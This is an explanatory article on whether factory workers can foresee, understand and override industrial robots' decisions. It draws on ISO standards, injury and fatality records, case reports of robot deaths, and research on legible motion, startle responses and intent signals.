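# Can factory workers foresee, understand and stop what robots decide?

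## What does a factory robot decide, and what would it mean to control it?

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools in a factory. For most of the history of industrial robots, engineers programmed every movement in advance, and fences kept people away while the robots ran. Some robots now choose as they work which part to fetch, which path to take and how fast to move, and some do this within reach of workers. Whether those workers can foresee such choices, understand them and cancel them when someone could be injured or killed depends a good deal on the robot and the kind of choice.

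### The machines

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes technical standards for the industry. Its draft *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025) defines a robot broadly as a programmed, powered mechanism with a degree of autonomy. Autonomy here means the ability to carry out intended tasks based on the machine's current state and sensor readings, without human intervention. Four kinds of factory machine fit this definition.

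The classic factory robot is an arm that welds, paints or stacks inside a fenced cell, which nobody can enter while the arm is running. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020), which drew on nine interviews with robot makers, research institutes and manufacturers in Germany, France and Italy, notes that these cells take up floor space.

Other arms work in the open, close to people, and rely for safety on sensors that detect a person or on limits to the arm's force. One manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that "collaborative robotics is slow-motion robotics", because the safety limits kept speeds low. Use has grown since, but EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, cites a 2024 survey of working conditions in which only 10% of respondents in industry reported such robots at their workplace.

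Mobile robots travel under their own control. The simplest, the automated guided vehicle, follows a predetermined path using markers or outside commands, while others plan their own route. In June 2026 Amazon unveiled a warehouse robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

Humanoid robots have a body, a head and limbs, and move like a person. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reported more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. The industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), still expects no mass adoption of humanoids as all-purpose factory helpers in the near or medium term.

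Arms are far more numerous. According to the IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026), a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and factories installed over 600,000 new ones. Manufacturing now averages 152 robots per 10,000 employees worldwide and 1,066 in South Korea. The number of robots in operation has more than doubled in seven years, Jane Heffner, the federation's president, said in a statement in The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026).

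These totals cover only manipulators programmable in three or more axes. IFR counts most vehicles separately, and records 117,000 transport and logistics robots for 2025. The totals also do not separate arms that replay a program from arms that choose their own actions. Arms that choose their own actions are probably still a small group, since IFR expects wide adoption of AI in traditional industrial robotics to take another five to ten years.

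### Why the standard dropped the "collaborative robot"

Many manufacturers still sell robot arms for open workplaces as collaborative robots, or cobots, but the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, dropped the term in its 2025 edition. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of the standard for companies that install robots, explains that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. ISO (2025) made the same change in the part for robot makers.

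ISO defines a robot application as including the arm with its gripper or tool, the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machinery, any of which can change the risk. For example, ISO compares a small but harmful load, a hot metal bolt, with a large but harmless one, a box of paper tissues. An arm described as "collaborative" on its data sheet may be safe when carrying the tissues but dangerous when carrying the bolt. The functions that let people come close may also be in the arm, in a separate device such as a scanner, or partly in both, so a test of the arm alone could miss some of them.

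Rosanne Jessop, who runs the Australian and New Zealand branch of the safety company Pilz, said in Packaging News' *What's in a name?* that the same robot can stand in a fenced cell or in an open space, and only the surroundings differ. The American standard, R15.06, has moved in the same direction, Manufacturing Dive reported.

In a collaborative application, a person and a moving robot share a safeguarded space, where safeguards are active, for at least part of the work. They don't necessarily share the job. EU-OSHA distinguishes coexistence, where person and robot only work side by side, from cooperation, where they have a common goal but independent tasks, and from collaboration proper, as when both lift and position one heavy object. Most current installations involve only coexistence. This part of the ISO standard excludes the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform,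 a gap that matters as machines become more mobile.

### The gearbox bench

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example with round figures. A worker and a robot arm fit gearbox housings at a shared bench. The arm chooses which part to bring next, what path to take and how fast to move. Each housing weighs 4 kg, and the arm carries it at up to 1 metre per second.

An arm with these figures can still do harm, though. ISO's draft vocabulary defines "reduced speed" for an arm as at most 250 millimetres per second. The gearbox arm can move four times as fast. At that speed the housing carries 2 joules instead of an eighth of a joule, sixteen times as much, because the energy of motion rises with the square of speed. The arm's own moving mass adds further energy.

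### Three grades of decision

A machine decision is a choice among possible actions that a robot's control system makes during operation, without a person selecting the action. Control systems vary widely in how much freedom they have to make such choices.

A robot with a fixed program has hardly any decisions to make. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on embodied AI for industry*, describe the usual arrangement, in which engineers prepare the movements beforehand and the robot repeats them at the fixed rhythm of the line. At the gearbox bench, the arm would take the housing from slot one, then from slot two, and so on. If slot two were empty, the arm would still reach into it and close its gripper.

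Even here the programmer may not specify the arm's whole route. Under what ISO calls pose-to-pose control, the programmer sets the positions that the arm must pass through, and the controller calculates how to get from one to the next. The route is the same each time. ISO's draft also warns that near certain joint configurations, called singularities, a simple movement of the robot's hand can require some joints to move very fast, which the operator may not expect. An arm can therefore startle a worker even when it is following its program exactly.

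Rules that depend on sensor readings give the machine more to decide. An engineer might program an arm to take from the right rack if the camera finds the left one empty, and to slow down if the scanner detects a person closer than a set distance. The arm then selects its action during the work, so two cycles in a row can differ. Somebody still wrote each possible response and could look it up, but this helps the engineer more than the worker, who has to know both the rules and what the sensors have registered to predict what the arm will do. Because conditions combine, ten yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 different situations, more than anyone on a shift will have seen.

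A learned controller is control software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by an engineer. One current type is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary words into robot movements. At the gearbox bench, such a controller might pass over the nearest housing, take one from the back of the rack and bring it round in a curve. The choice need not be random, and the arm might well do the same again given the same camera image. But nobody can look the action up, because the makers never listed it in any document.

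*Emergent risks to workplace safety* (Jansen, van der Beek and colleagues, 2018), a report for the Dutch labour ministry, warned that self-learning software, combined with more mobility and more freedom to decide, could eventually make robots less predictable to the people working with them. Learned control has advanced a great deal since then, but it has been slower to reach factories. Yu and colleagues find that general-purpose systems of this kind are still hard to deploy in industry, because factories need precision, reliable timing, long periods of operation without faults, and verifiable safety limits. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* says that AI-driven autonomy makes testing and human oversight both more necessary and more complex.

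### Which part of the machine decides what

One robot can contain all three grades at once because its control system has layers. Manufacturers name the layers differently, but the layers usually do three jobs.

Task planning breaks the work into steps and puts them in order. At the gearbox bench, the robot chooses the next housing at this stage. Motion control then works out the path, the speed and the movement of each joint. Factory staff can rewrite the program for the task, but they can't change much of the software beneath it. ISO describes a separate control program that sets the robot's basic capabilities and responses, and only the manufacturer can change it after installation.

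Safety control watches over both. It consists of safety functions, which are functions of the control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. EU-OSHA lists four methods by which they can protect a person in a collaborative application:

- Monitored standstill: the arm halts when someone enters the shared space and stays still, with its power on, until the person has left.
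- Hand-guided control: the arm moves only while the operator guides it.
- Speed and separation monitoring: both may move, and sensors keep a safe distance between them. The arm slows, takes another path or stops if the person comes too near.
- Power and force limiting: the two may touch, and the system keeps the force and pressure of the contact below set limits.

The safety control decides whether a movement may continue, while the layers above it, or the worker, judge whether the movement is a good idea. If the planner at the gearbox bench picks a housing with a cracked flange, the safety control lets the arm proceed as long as speed, distance or force stays within bounds, because it has no information about flanges. If the housing is good but the worker leans in to pick up a dropped screw, the safety control triggers a protective stop, which a safeguard sets off automatically, even though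 nothing was wrong with the choice of housing.

Learned controllers have so far been used mostly at the higher levels of robot control. Yu and colleagues describe designs that separate high-level reasoning from real-time control, in large part because of timing. They give 20 milliseconds as the longest acceptable delay in motion control when assembling very small electronic parts, and 50 milliseconds as the limit for responding to an impending collision when handling semiconductor wafers. Large neural networks can take a varying amount of time to produce an answer, which is a problem when the joints need a new command on schedule. These limits are specific to those industries, and a slow transport vehicle can tolerate longer delays. Yu and colleagues also want certified safety measures in factories, and do not accept a network's general tendency to avoid collisions as a substitute.

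Choosing a part and planning the movement towards it are not always separate steps. A vision-language-action model can produce both together, with no written plan for anyone to inspect. The safety control underneath can still be conventional, as it is at the gearbox bench, where a learned controller chooses the part, path and speed, and a separate safety control enforces the limits.

### What control would consist of

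For a worker at a shared bench, keeping a robot under control means that at least three conditions are met, and a robot can meet one while failing the others.

Foreseeability means the worker can tell what the robot will do next, early enough to act on it. Comprehensibility means the worker understands why the robot is doing something well enough to judge whether it is right. Cancellation, or override, means a person ends or replaces a machine decision before it does harm.

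A worker may be able to predict what a robot will do without knowing why. Suppose the gearbox arm swings wide to the left on every trip, around a spot where nothing stands. Within a day or two, the worker knows the detour and keeps clear of it. The arm's map may still include an object that was removed months ago, or the controller may be avoiding a certain joint configuration. The worker does not need to know the reason as long as nothing changes. But when somebody moves the rack, the worker can no longer rely on the old path and cannot tell whether a new one is a correction or a fault.

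A worker may also get a good, clear explanation of a robot's decision but be unable to stop it. For example, a screen beside the bench shows that the arm is skipping housing six because its bearing seat is scratched, and is fetching housing seven instead. When the arm is halfway across, the worker notices a colleague's hand in the way, but the red button is at the far end of the bench, too far away to reach in time.

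The arm may also be stoppable but unpredictable. Suppose the button is within easy reach and works every time, but the arm takes a different path on each trip. The worker has to recognise a dangerous movement before pressing the button, which is hard when the path is unfamiliar. The worker can stop the arm at every doubt and ruin the day's output, or wait until the danger is obvious, when it may be too late. A stop button gives a worker much less control when the worker cannot foresee what the arm will do.

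Halting an arm does not necessarily cancel the decision behind it. Under ISO's definition, a protective stop keeps the program's place so that it can restart, and the gearbox arm may then continue along the same path that made the worker flinch. ISO's draft also describes a semi-autonomous mode in which a person's input can override the program, for instance in steering, and the program can override the person, for instance to avoid a collision. Someone has to decide at the design stage which one prevails.

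A worker may not need control over a robot to be safe from it. A person outside a fence is safe without knowing what the arm will do next. Good safety control could in principle protect a person at a shared bench too, by keeping the arm away from them even if they foresee nothing and never touch a button. Where safety is complete, the worker's own control matters less for preventing injury and death.

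Such protection is rarely complete. Jansen and colleagues wanted a dependable "soft cage" of sensors and software to replace the physical one, but they granted that no design can foresee everything. Power and force limiting, for example, usually can't trigger a stop until there has been contact. EU-OSHA therefore asks that the arm's movements be logical and predictable to the operator, to reduce unintended contacts, and that the operator be able to stop the robot with a single action. In the closest form of shared work, then, protection already depends on a worker who can anticipate the arm.

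## How have robots injured people, and which kind of control was missing?

Most of the robots that have killed workers were an older type than the arm at the gearbox bench. They repeated a program, often behind a fence, and many of the victims had entered the robot's work area to fix, clean or check something.

### The counts

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths over the 26 years. Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each description to confirm that a robot had played a part. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the deaths and mobile robots in seven. In 32 cases, the robot was moving under its own power when it came into contact with the worker.

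At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. In 12 of the 17 descriptions that named the type of maintenance, the worker was doing a short job, either clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Maintenance appeared in 42% of the descriptions from 1992 to 2004 and in 73% of the later ones, but the later descriptions were also more detailed, so better record-keeping may explain part of the rise.

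Nonfatal injuries follow a similar pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 robot accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The remaining 46% happened "in operation", though mostly not during normal running. Typically, people were removing foreign material without properly stopping the robot, checking products, or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved.

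Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of these accidents to unsafe behaviour, most often entering a dangerous area. That label doesn't explain much. Workers have to reach a jam to clear it, and calling this unsafe behaviour doesn't explain why the robot could still move.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in severe-injury reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US safety regulator. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers or fracturing heads and torsos. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. They accounted for 30% of these accidents, but 17% of the deaths Layne studied. Mobile robots may have become more common, or their accidents may be less often fatal.

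The largest and mildest set of cases comes from *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which identified 1,076 claims. In 85% of them, the worker missed no more than a week of work. Robots on a fixed base were involved in 87%. About a fifth of the claims came from overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and in 19% the robot had no power, so many of the claims had nothing to do with what a robot decided.

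Annual claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues think that safety standards and better technology may have helped, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. They classed 76% of the claims as collaborative, but that category probably includes a lot of work with ordinary robots. It covers assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, and half the period came before the first US standards for collaborative arms.

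All these totals depend on what counts as a robot. In Claims Journal (2019), NIOSH complained of "a lack of standard classification codes for robot-related injuries", which forces researchers to search for keywords. NIOSH had earlier counted 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). That is twenty more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne thinks the keyword search probably missed some deaths because it left out terms such as "manipulator".

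Injury records also can't show how often control worked, only how it failed, because a worker who sees the arm coming and stops it in time files no claim.

### Robots that were already running

On 25 January 1979, the inventory system in an automated parts store at a Ford plant in Michigan was having problems, and Robert Williams, aged 25, went to fetch parts by hand. Posch (2026) writes in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* that Williams climbed to the third level of the storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour.

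Williams had been sent into the vehicle's path because of a fault in another part of the system. The vehicle itself still worked and had never stopped, so it did not start unexpectedly. Williams may have known in general that it was still running, but with his back to it he had little chance of foreseeing that it was about to reach his shelf. He could not stop it from there, and nobody else was in a position to notice that it needed stopping.

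In 1984 a 34-year-old operator of a die-casting robot crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back end of the robot pinned him against a fixed pole. CDC (1985), the US public health agency to which NIOSH belongs, described this as the country's first documented robot death, although Layne now dates the first to 1979. The operator had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. He must have known that the robot was running, but he seems to have missed that its rear would swing towards the pole. According to CDC, the other workers did not seem to have recognised this hazard either, so a colleague watching him might have seen no reason to warn him.

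The death on 29 March 2018 is harder to attribute to ignorance. According to OSHA's summary, reproduced in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, a 63-year-old worker entered a cell to adjust a sensor, then told the operator to restart the equipment to see whether the problem was gone. The worker watched all three robots complete two cycles. During the third cycle, the worker entered the area of one robot, which came down, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a fixture that holds parts in place. A probe on the jig pierced the worker's skull.

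The worker probably knew more than most victims about what the robot would do, having asked for the restart and just watched the same movements twice. The summary gives no reason why the worker went in. The worker may have misjudged the moment or mistaken a pause between two movements for the end of the cycle. It is also unclear from the summary whether the operator could see into that part of the cell and so might have been able to stop the robot. If the operator had no view, the only protection left would have been a safeguard that held the robot still while someone was within its reach, and that safeguard was either missing or did not work.

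A similar impulse may have led to an operator's death at a US cheese manufacturer at 3:50 one morning in February 2024. The employer told OSHA that he may have entered a palletizer, a machine that stacks goods on pallets, to straighten a crooked box. A sweeper arm pinned him against a column, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Palletizer Machine*.

### Robots that started again

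Another palletizer killed a man in September 2026, at the Ottogi SF food plant in Goseong, South Korea. This time the machine had stopped with a fault during a loading test, and two workers went in to inspect it, according to the company disclosure summarised in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026). One came out, assumed the other had left too, and pressed the reset button. The robot moved again and trapped the second man, a contractor's employee in his forties, between its arm and a pallet. He died four days later.

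Accounts differ on what he was doing. 설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, reported that staff had told the workers to leave and that he was still inside, tidying products on the pallet. According to 서울신문's *[속보] 로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026), he was checking underneath the robot when the arm crushed him against the floor. In both accounts he was close to a stationary robot and had no obvious way of knowing that a colleague was about to press reset.

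The colleague at the button had all the control that the victim lacked. He could foresee the movement because he was about to cause it, and he could have prevented it by waiting. But he did not know where the victim was, and making the robot more predictable would not have changed that.

A procedure called lockout and tagout could have let the victim prevent the restart without foreseeing it. Before entering a machine, people lock its energy supply off and attach a tag to show that someone is at work. 최 (2026) reported in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* that South Korea's labour ministry found nobody had done this. The ministry also found that the man's regular job was driving a forklift and did not involve maintaining robots. At the end of September, the ministry and the police were still investigating how he came to be sent in.

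Several US cases resemble this one. Layne recounts that a laser-guided forklift reactivated and crushed a warehouse worker who was removing debris from it. Another victim had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine it served automatically began a cycle. In 2017, a robot cycled while a worker was adjusting guide rails inside its cell and pinned him against a conveyor. He survived with a puncture wound to the chest, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot*.

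A robot that is standing still may have no power, have a fault, or be waiting for the next part, and a worker inside the cell may not be able to tell which. Workers need to know why a robot has stopped as much as why it moves, and this kind of comprehensibility was probably missing in these cases.

Some safeguards depend on an assumption about where people are. An interlock on a door keeps a machine from running while the door is open, but it can't detect whether someone is inside once the door is closed. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* reports that in 2019 a US worker who was troubleshooting a laser went into a machine and closed the interlocked door, and the robotic arm ruptured his intestines.

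The death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, in 1981 involved a different failure. The robot could be stopped, but nobody present knew how. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it. By Posch's account, he then set off the arm by accident while it was in manual mode. His colleagues were close enough to help, but they did not know the controls or that opening the fence would stop the robot.

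### Robots that reacted to a sensor

Some robots start when a sensor detects a person. In one case Layne describes, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck and killed a worker. The machine's decision was based on a written rule, but the person beside the platform could hardly have foreseen it without knowing where the sensor was.

News reports of a death in South Korea in November 2023 said a robot had mistaken a man for a box. The robot may have needed less judgement than this suggests, although the death sounds more like a machine's fatal choice than any other discussed here. If the arm was programmed to grip whatever tripped the sensor at the pick-up point, a man's chest would have triggered it just as a box would. A camera system trained to recognise boxes could also have mistaken him for one, in which case the error was in learned software. The description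 in the reports fits both cases, so it doesn't show which kind of decision killed him.

The difference might not have mattered much to the man in front of the arm. In either case, he would have needed to know that the robot was live and that standing there could make it move.

### Unexpected starts and machine decisions

Most robot deaths may plausibly come from ordinary programmed machines that start unexpectedly, and few from a robot's own choice. The evidence supports the part about ordinary machines fairly well. Layne judged that most of the 41 deaths involved traditional industrial robots, and in nearly all the cases above the robot seems to have followed its program or commands from a person at the controls.

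The claim about unexpected starts has weaker support. Layne did not count them, and in the 1979, 1984 and 2018 cases the robot was already working. Among the 369 Korean accidents, Lee and colleagues list only 13 under "random operation by others", the heading that best fits a colleague pressing reset. Other headings, such as troubleshooting, may also include restarts, but these figures don't support treating restarts as the main cause. It is safer to conclude that people die when they are within reach of a robot that still has power, whether it is running, waiting or about to restart.

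The cases do not sort neatly by which kind of control was missing. Foreseeability failed most clearly in 1979 and 1984, when the danger came from behind or from an unexpected end of the robot. When a stationary machine started moving, the victims had not known what state it was in. The 2018 victim seems to have had a good deal of both foresight and knowledge of the machine's state. Cancellation failed in every case, since otherwise there would have been no injury, but the reasons differed. Nobody was watching Williams, Urada's colleagues did not know how to stop the arm, and the man at Ottogi SF had no lock on the power. An Ohio worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel ran over his hand.

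None of these studies or case reports documents a serious injury caused by a learned controller's choice, but this is weak evidence that such controllers are safe. Layne's data end in 2017, the Ohio claims in 2020 and the OSHA reports in 2022, and learned control was still rare in factories after that. The records would also be unlikely to reveal such a case. Ohio's claims describe each accident in only one to three sentences, and Suresh and colleagues put "autonomous" and "automatic" robots in a single category, which doesn't distinguish a vehicle that chose its route from one that followed a fixed track. Including the robot's model number in injury reports, as they suggest, would help, but two arms of the same model can run different software.

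## Can workers foresee what a robot will do next?

Robert Williams had his back to the vehicle that killed him, and the man at Ottogi SF was beside a robot that was standing still. Clearer movement would not have warned either of them. But a worker who shares a bench with a robot arm can usually see it, and may be able to tell its next move from how it starts moving, or from a light or display that signals it.

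### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that moving as people expect can conflict with making the robot's goal clear, though engineers had often assumed that the first would ensure the second. Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible when an observer who does not know the goal can work it out early and with confidence. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to that between writing a diary in one's usual hand and writing more carefully for someone else to read.

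If the robot runs a fixed program and the worker knows the order, the worker needs only predictable motion. When the arm chooses the housing itself, the worker doesn't know the goal at the start of each trip, so legible motion becomes more useful.

Dragan and Srinivasa turn both properties into numbers. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, and they give each path a cost, C, which might simply be its length. Then

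predictability = exp(−C)

and the cheapest path is the most predictable one.

Legibility depends on what the observer believes while the arm is still moving. After part of the path, the probability that the observer assigns to a goal G is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V_start − V_now)

P(G) is the probability of goal G before the arm moves, V_start is the lowest cost of reaching G from the starting point, and V_now is the lowest cost of reaching it from the arm's present position. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Dividing each goal's result by the sum of the results for all the goals makes the probabilities add up to 1. The cost of the path already travelled cancels because it is the same for every goal. A goal therefore becomes more probable as the arm approaches it faster than it approaches the others.

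A path's legibility is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) makes early moments count more. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily to zero.

### One reach, two paths

Suppose two housings stand 20 cm apart on the gearbox bench, 80 cm ahead of the gripper, which starts on the centre line between them. The arm is reaching for the right-hand one. Suppose also that each centimetre of path has a weight of 0.2, and that the worker initially thinks the arm is equally likely to reach for either housing. Both are equally far from the start, so only the gripper's remaining distance to each affects the odds. Each centimetre by which the gripper is closer to the right housing than to the left multiplies the odds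 on the right one by about 1.22.

The straight path is about 81 cm long. A curved path that bulges to 15 cm right of the centre line, 5 cm further out than the housing itself, is about 84 cm long. The worker's belief in the right housing would develop as follows:

| Movement completed | Weight | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| One quarter | 3 | 54% | 66% |
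| Half | 2 | 62% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 1 | 78% | 91% |
| Legibility (weighted average) | | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Halfway through, the gripper is 40.3 cm from the right housing on either path, but it is 42.7 cm from the left housing on the straight path and 47.2 cm on the curved one. Bending away from the left housing makes it look like a less likely goal, and the arm loses hardly any progress towards the right one. However, the curved path's predictability score is only 55% of the straight path's.

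At the arm's full speed of 1 metre per second, the whole reach takes less than a second, so the worker gets the clearer signal only a few tenths of a second sooner. At ISO's reduced speed of 250 millimetres per second, the reach takes more than three seconds, so the worker has time to act on an early clue.

The most legible path also depends on the layout. With three housings in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, since a bend either way would suggest a neighbour. Dragan and Srinivasa's method can move the arm closer to an obstacle than people expect if this makes the two goals easier to tell apart. If the obstacle is a worker's elbow, the clearer path is also more dangerous, unless the safety control stops the arm from getting too close.

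### What observers made of the curves

To test the formulas, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earned more points for an early correct answer. They averaged 6.75 points for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, while random guessing would have earned 2.5. Other viewers rated how well each path matched the one they had imagined, and rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Both effect sizes were small.

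The ratings for HERB did not fit the theory, because viewers found its direct path no more expected than its curved one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different paths with five different reasons. One person thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. If people disagree this much about what is efficient for a machine, no single path will be predictable to everyone who works at the bench.

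A curve can also be too wide. Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven paths for the moving dot, from straight to extreme, and collected 297 usable responses. Viewers did better as the curve widened, but stopped improving beyond a moderate width. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who watched the extreme curve were less confident about the goal than those who watched the moderate one, and more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object. The researchers therefore limited how inefficient a path may become for the sake of clarity.

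Watching a video is much easier than fitting a gearbox next to a moving arm. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) studied a physical task shared by a person and a robot, and reported smoother collaboration and more trust or comfort. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applied the idea to a robot that helps a person steer towards a goal. Legible motion cut users' effort by 27%, but the task took 11.13 seconds instead of 9.91. If a whole production line slowed by that much, it would lose about 11% of its output, so a factory may well prefer the straight path.

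Most of this mathematics also assumes an observer who sees everything. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa) points out that real observers watch from one place, which biases what they perceive. A worker at the end of the bench would see a sideways bend in the robot's path mostly as a change in depth, which is hard to judge.

### Movements that make people flinch

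A worker may know where a robot arm is going and still be surprised by when it comes. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) studied the startled movements that can follow in *Expectable Motion Unit*. They asked 29 people to answer a quiz on a tablet while an arm traced squares 44 cm away. The arm then moved towards them and stopped 0 to 25 cm from the tablet. It approached at 0.25 metres per second in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 metre per second in another. Two observers checked the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as rapid blinks, jerking shoulders and frozen hands.

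The first approach produced many more of these signs than any later one, although the participants knew the robot was moving. Kirschner and colleagues left the first approach out of their model because participants had not expected it at all. Leaving it out makes sense for a model of routine work, but the first approach resembles the situations in which foresight matters most, such as a new worker's first day or an arm that starts moving again after a long pause.

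From the remaining trials, they derived a rule that slows the arm as it gets closer, so that no more than 15% of approaches startle anyone. They tried the rule on eleven people:

- At 15 cm or more, the observers saw a startled reaction in at most 5% of approaches.
- At 10 cm, they saw one in 13%.
- At 5 cm, one observer counted 19% and the other 14%.
- At the closest point, about 4 cm from the person's fingertips, they counted 25% and 50%.

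Kirschner and colleagues count this as a success at five of the six distances they tested, though the result at 5 cm depends on whose count one uses. At the closest distance, people flinched even though the rule had slowed the arm to 3 cm per second. The percentages are rough because there were so few participants, but they suggest that slowing the arm is not enough to prevent flinching at very close range. A flinch can also cause an injury if it throws a hand into the arm's path.

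### Lights, voices and eyes

A robot can signal its next move so that people don't have to infer it. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of signal on a mobile platform: strips of coloured light, and a small humanoid robot mounted on top that turned its head, pointed and spoke. Ninety-seven people watched videos online, and 139 saw the machine in a Munich museum.

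When the platform was about to turn, 77% of viewers understood the humanoid, but only 33% understood a moving yellow light modelled on car indicators. Lights worked far better for reporting a fault: 77% of viewers recognised one from a flashing red light, and 91% from the humanoid. Most people already associate red with trouble, but they seem not to recognise the yellow light as a turn signal away from a road. Both methods together produced 65% correct answers online but only 35% in the museum, so video tests probably overstate how well such signals work.

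None of these viewers had any training. A factory can teach its staff what a yellow light means, so 33% probably understates how well a regular crew would do. The figure may be more realistic for contractors and people sent over from another job, like the forklift driver who died at Ottogi SF. Speech may work less well in a noisy hall where people wear ear protection.

Schreiter and colleagues combined the humanoid's gaze with pointing, so it is unclear how much the gaze contributed. When they removed the speech from one message, in which the humanoid looked and pointed at an object blocking the platform, the share of people who recognised a fault fell from 54% to 28%. With the red light, the share was 77%. Viewers could not choose "path blocked" as an answer, so those who thought the robot was asking for attention were close to right. Even so, the result gives little support for relying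 on gaze and gestures alone.

A robot's eyes can also give a false impression, because people misjudge how much of a scene it can see. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) tested four ways of showing people a robot's real field of view, in a shared assembly task with 41 participants. Making the robot's eye sockets look deeper helped people judge its vision more accurately, and a manufacturer could also make them physically deeper. The worry on a factory floor is that someone will step in front of a humanoid, wrongly believing it has seen them.

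### Showing the path

Arrows projected on the floor are more specific than a flashing light, and *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which people found them more acceptable. It also cites a 2024 study of robots in narrow hallways, in which newcomers preferred a robot to tell them what to do, while experienced users preferred to hear what it was going to do. Knowing a robot's plan seems most useful to people who already know how to respond to it.

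Augmented-reality glasses can draw the same arrows without a projector. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) had 30 people walk through a cluttered room in a mock search-and-rescue task while a robot dog scouted ahead. Half wore glasses that drew red arrows on the floor along the next 4.5 metres of the robot's path, and the other half saw the same arrows on a phone map. The researchers paused the task three times to ask where the robot was, what it was doing and what would happen next.

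The glasses helped people locate the robot. At the first stop, 13 of 15 people wearing them knew where it was, compared with 7 of 15 phone users. But the glasses did not improve people's answers about what the robot would do next, even though its path was drawn on the floor. They also did not help people notice a remote-controlled car, a low obstacle or a passer-by. Eye tracking suggested this was because people with glasses looked less at a map but turned their attention to the graphics instead of the room.

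Moving the arrows from a phone to the floor did not help people anticipate the robot. Both groups had the arrows, so the result does not show that displaying a path is useless. A gearbox worker knows the workplace better than a searcher knows a maze, but has to look at the part in hand. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* criticises earlier research on signals for assuming that a person gives the robot full attention.

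### Leaving the distance to the worker

Many collaborative applications slow or stop the robot arm when someone comes near. San Martin, Kildal and Lazkano (2023), in *You Can Go Your Own Way, but Keep Me Informed*, argue that this behaviour can leave workers less sure of what will happen, because they cannot tell whether the robot will react this time. They therefore keep watching it, and some may stay further away than they need to so that they don't slow it down.

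In one proposal, the robot keeps to its course and speed, and colours and sounds in a headset show the worker where the robot is and where it is heading. The worker then decides how close to get. The robot stops only if contact is imminent.

Eight people tried this in a pilot, placing sheets of paper on a table for the robot to inspect. Each did the task three times. Six people never entered the innermost danger zone. The other two entered it once each, for 0.4 and 1.1 seconds, and the robot stopped. Participants said they felt safe, though two complained of too much information.

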